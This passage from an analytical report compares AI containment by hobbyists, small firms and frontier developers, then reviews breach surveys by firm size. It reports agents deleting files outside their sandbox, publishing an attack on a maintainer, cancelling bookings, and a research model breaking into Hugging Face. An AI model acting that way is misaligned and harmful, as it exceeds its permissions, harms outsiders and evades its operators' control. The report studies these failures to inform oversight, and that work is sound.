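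Someone who runs a model fully offline has a protection that a company selling access to its models can't have, because an agent without a connection can't attack a gym or a software maintainer. The agent can still damage the computer it runs on. In October 2026 Parvez Mohammed tested OpenClaw on a Mac mini with a small local model. The agent changed and deleted files outside its assigned folder, although it refused one request to create one there, according to ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026). OpenClaw's security check had warned that the sandbox was off. This was a deliberate test, but in a similar accident the victim would usually be the owner, who has a strong reason to notice.

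Going offline also removes much of what people want from a personal agent, such as sending messages and booking things. It is safest for people who use a model to write, summarise or program on one machine. There may be many of them, but their agents are unlikely to hurt strangers anyway.

Some individuals and smaller firms isolate their experiments well. To find out what a stranger could change on an exposed Ollama server, the blogger insecurestack experimented only on their own. Aikido used an imitation gym, so the two cancelled bookings belonged to nobody. Both kept a risky test away from other people's systems, which Irregular's environment failed to do for some of the most capable models. But insecurestack and Aikido are security specialists who publish their work, so they are weak evidence of how ordinary owners behave. The matplotlib agent's owner, who meant well, is more typical.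 They ran the agent in a proper virtual machine but barely supervised it.

Small operators' weak models have protected them more reliably than their good habits have. Only about 13% of the running models in Censys' 2025 snapshot were larger than ten gigabytes. In the SentinelLABS data, the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, at least 200 times smaller than Kimi K3. Models like these can mishandle files or write spam, but they are poor at the long series of steps that OpenAI's agents carried out in July.

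That protection is weakening. Models that fit on a home computer match the leading ones' capabilities about a year later, and an owner who connects OpenClaw to a hosted model doesn't have to wait. The matplotlib and gym agents both used hosted models, so the developers' safeguards were in place, at least in principle. But the incidents, which involved a blog post and a class booking, didn't look much like the hacking that such safeguards are designed to catch.

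### What nobody has to report

Small operators have no general duty to report a containment failure. The incident-reporting laws in California and New York don't cover them, and a hobbyist whose agent does something alarming can delete it and tell no one. Large developers have also kept quiet about incidents, as Google did until a newspaper asked, but a newspaper can't question a hobbyist it has never heard of.

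The reports that exist are voluntary. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) collected 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw and identified 521 weaknesses from them. The largest group, at 35%, was access problems, such as exposed interfaces and agents with overly broad permissions. These findings are useful for deciding what to fix, and they fit the results of the scans. They can't show how often agents go wrong, because people who post on GitHub know more than most owners and people don't report problems they haven't noticed.

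Cases involving outsiders become public only if the victim or owner speaks up. Shambaugh was unusually well placed to do so because he already knew about OpenClaw, recognised that an agent had written the attack, and had a blog and several free hours to answer it. He expects "the next thousand people won't be ready". If Andrew had not told the story, the gym member might have assumed the booking system had made a mistake.

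The Shamblog calls for rules that would identify AI agents, make them traceable to their owners and hold the owners liable for the agents' actions. Such rules would have helped in the matplotlib case, where it took days for anyone to claim the agent, but they would be hard to enforce against someone running an open-weight model at home who doesn't want to be found. insecurestack would start with the hosting companies, which advertise servers for running models but do little to warn customers about leaving them open. This is more modest and probably more practical, since a hosting company knows who its customers are and can shut a server down. SentinelLABS points out that on home networks there is often nobody who can do that.

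Poor reporting makes it hard to compare small operators with frontier developers, but a bigger problem is that no small operator is known to have had a system as capable as a developer's strongest internal model. The scans of Ollama and OpenClaw all date from April 2026 or earlier, before Kimi K3.1 Pro gave anyone who could rent enough chips hacking ability close to that of Mythos 5. The owners in the documented cases used models that developers had already judged fit to release, and usually ran one agent at a time.

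Nobody therefore knows how well a small group would have contained the research model that broke into Hugging Face. The group would have had fewer agents and a simpler network, but no security team to raise an alarm. If its members had treated the agents as the matplotlib agent's owner did, they might have read the reports and left the agents running.

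## Security breaches in large and small organisations

Research on ordinary cybersecurity offers partial evidence on whether large companies can contain dangerous AI models better than small groups, which nobody has tested directly. Studies comparing organisations of different sizes find that large ones have much better defences than small ones but also report more breaches.

### The British survey

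The most representative figures come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in April 2026. The research company Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 about the previous 12 months.

| Size | Employees | Businesses in the sample | Reported a breach or attack | Victim of a cybercrime |
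|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 1 to 9 | 1,154 | 42% | 17% |
| Small | 10 to 49 | 507 | 46% | 24% |
| Medium | 50 to 249 | 296 | 65% | 41% |
| Large | 250 or more | 155 | 69% | 48% |

The margin of error for large businesses is about eight percentage points, so they may not differ from medium ones. The gap between these two groups and smaller businesses is too wide to be due to chance.

"Breach or attack" includes many minor incidents. DSIT counts attempts that a firm's defences stopped, and by far the most common kind is phishing, in which staff receive fraudulent emails or end up on fraudulent websites. About half of the affected businesses experienced only phishing. Even the cybercrime figures consist mostly of phishing emails that somebody responded to or that attackers had aimed at a particular firm. Excluding phishing, 6% of large businesses were victims of a cybercrime, compared with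 3% of all businesses, but that 6% is only about nine of 155 firms.

The differences in defences are much larger.

| Security measure | All businesses | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step login | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Security monitoring tools, or monitoring of what users do | 48% | 80% | 91% |
| A formal plan for responding to incidents | 25% | 57% | 76% |
| A policy of installing security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% |
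| A review of risks from immediate suppliers | 15% | 30% | 48% |

Among micro businesses, 43% used two-step login and 21% had an incident plan. Large businesses were about twice as likely to use two-step login and more than three times as likely to have an incident plan.

Most organisations in DSIT's follow-up interviews had some kind of incident plan, but only a minority had tested theirs thoroughly. A large manufacturer admitted that its plan was untested and not fully written down, adding, "This keeps me awake at night." OpenAI's handling of the June alert suggests that a company with a capable security team can also respond badly.

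### Why better-defended firms report more breaches

Large firms attract more determined attackers than small ones because there is more to steal. One large travel company told DSIT's interviewers that criminals had researched a single person for 12 months before making fraudulent phone calls, and had nearly got half a million pounds.

A large firm also has more employees for attackers to deceive, more accounts to break into and more suppliers with some kind of access. Among large businesses, 47% had been impersonated or had staff impersonated, compared with 12% of all businesses.

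Large firms also detect more of the attacks against them. One told the interviewers that it blocks over 1,000 phishing attempts a week, a figure that would be hard to get without monitoring software. A small technology business had no systematic monitoring. DSIT suggests that small firms' lower figures may partly reflect weaker detection and reporting. It also couldn't tell whether phishing against larger organisations had increased or their software had become better at detecting it.

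The number of breaches a firm reports is the number of attacks, multiplied by the share that succeed, multiplied by the share of those that the firm notices. Better controls reduce the share that succeed, but better monitoring raises the share noticed. A firm with better controls can therefore look worse, as the following example with invented figures shows.

| | Firm A, with better controls | Firm B |
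|---|---|---|
| Attacks in a year | 100 | 100 |
| Share that the controls stop | 95% | 90% |
| Successful breaches | 5 | 10 |
| Share of breaches that the firm notices | 80% | 20% |
| Breaches it reports | 4 | 2 |
| Breaches it never learns about | 1 | 8 |

If Firm A suffers half as many breaches as Firm B but reports twice as many, a customer who compares only the reports would pick the firm that suffers more breaches.

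Now suppose that attackers target Firm A four times as often. It suffers 20 breaches and reports 16. Firm A still stops a larger share of attacks, but it has twice as many real breaches as Firm B, and the customer would be right to worry. Firm A reports more breaches in both scenarios, so the customer can't tell from the reports alone which one applies.

The gap in the British figures could also reflect differences in detection. If 75% of both large and micro businesses had been attacked, and 92% of the large victims and 56% of the micro victims had noticed, the survey would have produced the same 69% and 42%. These detection rates are also invented, and they probably exaggerate the effect, because most of the attacks are phishing emails, which staff can often recognise without special tools. Detection probably matters more for quiet break-ins, which a firm without logs may not notice.

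Poor detection can also make breaches appear to be falling. The share of businesses reporting a breach or attack fell from 50% to 43% in a year, mainly because fewer micro and small businesses identified phishing, according to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025). Criminals may have sent fewer phishing emails, or some small firms may have stopped noticing them. Organisations in the following year's interviews worried that AI was removing the bad grammar that used to give such emails away, which would make them harder to notice.

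### Serious incidents and their cost

Studies that count only serious incidents find a much bigger difference between large and small firms than the British survey did, where large businesses were about 1.6 times as likely as micro ones to report an attack. The Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025), which draws on public records of incidents and losses, found that smaller businesses have far more incidents in total, but that the rate per firm was 620 times higher among the largest corporations.

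Part of the difference is that Cyentia's largest corporations are far bigger than a British firm with 250 employees. Public records also over-represent well-known victims, because journalists and shareholders notice when a well-known company loses customer data, while a small firm may restore its files and tell nobody. The figure of 620 therefore probably overstates the difference in real risk, though publicity probably doesn't explain all of it.

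An earlier Cyentia analysis gave a smaller ratio. It put the yearly chance of a data breach at about 50% for the 250 American firms with the highest revenue and 2% for small and mid-sized companies, as Claims Journal (2020) reported, which makes a breach 25 times as likely at one of the large firms. At those rates, the 250 large firms would have about 125 breaches a year in total, but 10,000 smaller companies would have about 200 because there are so many more of them.

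Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches. Among victims of ransomware (software that locks up files until the owner pays) whose size was known, about 96% had fewer than 1,000 employees. Nearly all firms are that small, so this figure doesn't show that small firms are at greater risk. If, for illustration, 99.5% of firms were that small, large firms would make up 0.5% of firms but 4% of victims, and a large firm would be about eight times as likely to be hit as a small one. Verizon's data also comes from nearly a hundred contributors, such as police forces and incident-response companies, rather than from a random sample.

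Larger organisations do seem better at stopping an attack once it is under way. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 46% of organisations with 3,001 to 5,000 employees stopped a ransomware attack before the criminals could encrypt data or demand money, compared with 34% of those with 100 to 250. Sophos sells security products, so it has an interest in showing that defences work, but its result points the same way as the British data on controls. The advantage is modest, however. The larger organisations failed 54% of the time and the smaller ones 66%, so a larger organisation that faced more than about 1.2 times as many attacks as a smaller one would suffer more successful attacks.

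A breach costs a large firm more money than a small one, but usually a smaller share of its income. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* examined about 70,000 American cyber insurance claims for incidents since 2019, and about 38,000 of those claims had recorded losses.

| Annual revenue | Median loss | Loss as a share of revenue in the worst 2.5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Under $25 million | About $38,000 | Over 7% |
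| $25 million to $250 million | About $96,000 | No more than 2% |
| Over $250 million | About $283,000 | No more than 2% |

Typical losses also take up a larger share of revenue at smaller firms. A loss of $38,000 is at least 0.15% of revenue for any firm in the smallest group, while a loss of $283,000 is at most 0.11% for any firm in the largest. These figures cover only insured firms, and they leave out claims that paid nothing and uninsured costs such as damage to a firm's reputation. They are therefore better for comparing firms of different sizes than for estimating the full cost of a breach.

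### How far this applies to AI

These studies mainly measure people getting into an organisation, so they are most relevant to the theft of model weights and the misuse of accounts. The British survey gives some support to the worry that large organisations have more insiders who could do harm, as in the Google case. In 6% of large businesses, staff had accessed files or networks without permission, sometimes by accident, compared with 1% of businesses overall. Among firms that reported a breach or attack, 3% of the large ones had lost assets, trade secrets or intellectual property, compared with under 0.5% of all such firms.

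A frontier developer is a much more valuable target than an ordinary large firm. In Verizon's breach data, every small-business attacker with a known motive wanted money. In the information sector, which includes software and telecoms companies, 16% of breaches involved espionage. Hardly any of the 155 large businesses in the British sample would need to plan for the state operations that RAND's SL5 is meant to stop. Frontier developers probably also have stronger security than most of those businesses. These differences have opposite effects on the risk, so nobody can use the breach rate for large firms in general to work out a developer's chance of losing its weights.

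The surveys are even less useful for judging whether a model will escape. The 15 technical measures on DSIT's main list include malware protection, strong passwords and backups. A firewall can restrict outgoing traffic, but none of the 15 is specifically for that purpose. An agent also starts inside the organisation's systems, often with a valid login, so two-step login for employees does little to contain it.

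The evidence on supplier risk applies better to frontier AI developers. Verizon found that outside companies were involved in 48% of all breaches, and faults in software that many firms depend on caused some of the largest insurance losses. Fewer than half of Britain's large businesses formally review the risks from their immediate suppliers, and only 24% review those from their wider supply chain. Frontier developers had the same weakness when they relied on Irregular to keep their tests offline.

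Detection affects reports of AI containment failures in almost the same way as reports of other security breaches. Frontier developers keep more records than most small operators, so they will tend to report more containment failures even if they have fewer. But better detection at OpenAI can't explain why the July breach came to light, because Hugging Face noticed it first.

Insurance losses are a poor guide to the harm an AI system might do, because they measure what a breach costs the firm that suffered it. A small firm that could lose 7% of its revenue has a strong reason to protect itself. If an AI agent attacks someone else's systems, much of the harm falls on the victim, so the agent's operator has less reason to be careful, whether it is large or small.

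The data largely leave out the small operators who matter most here. DSIT excludes sole traders, and it doesn't cover hobbyists because they aren't businesses. The nearest group is micro businesses, which have employees and usually something to lose. Obscurity gives hobbyists little protection against ordinary criminals. Verizon describes many ransomware attacks as opportunistic, with attackers choosing victims whose passwords had already been stolen or who had left a device unpatched. An attacker who got into a hobbyist's computer that way could also take over an agent and any accounts it uses, much as strangers can use the model servers that owners leave open to the internet.

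Only 24% of British businesses that were using, adopting or actively considering AI had security practices to manage its risks. Another 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to.
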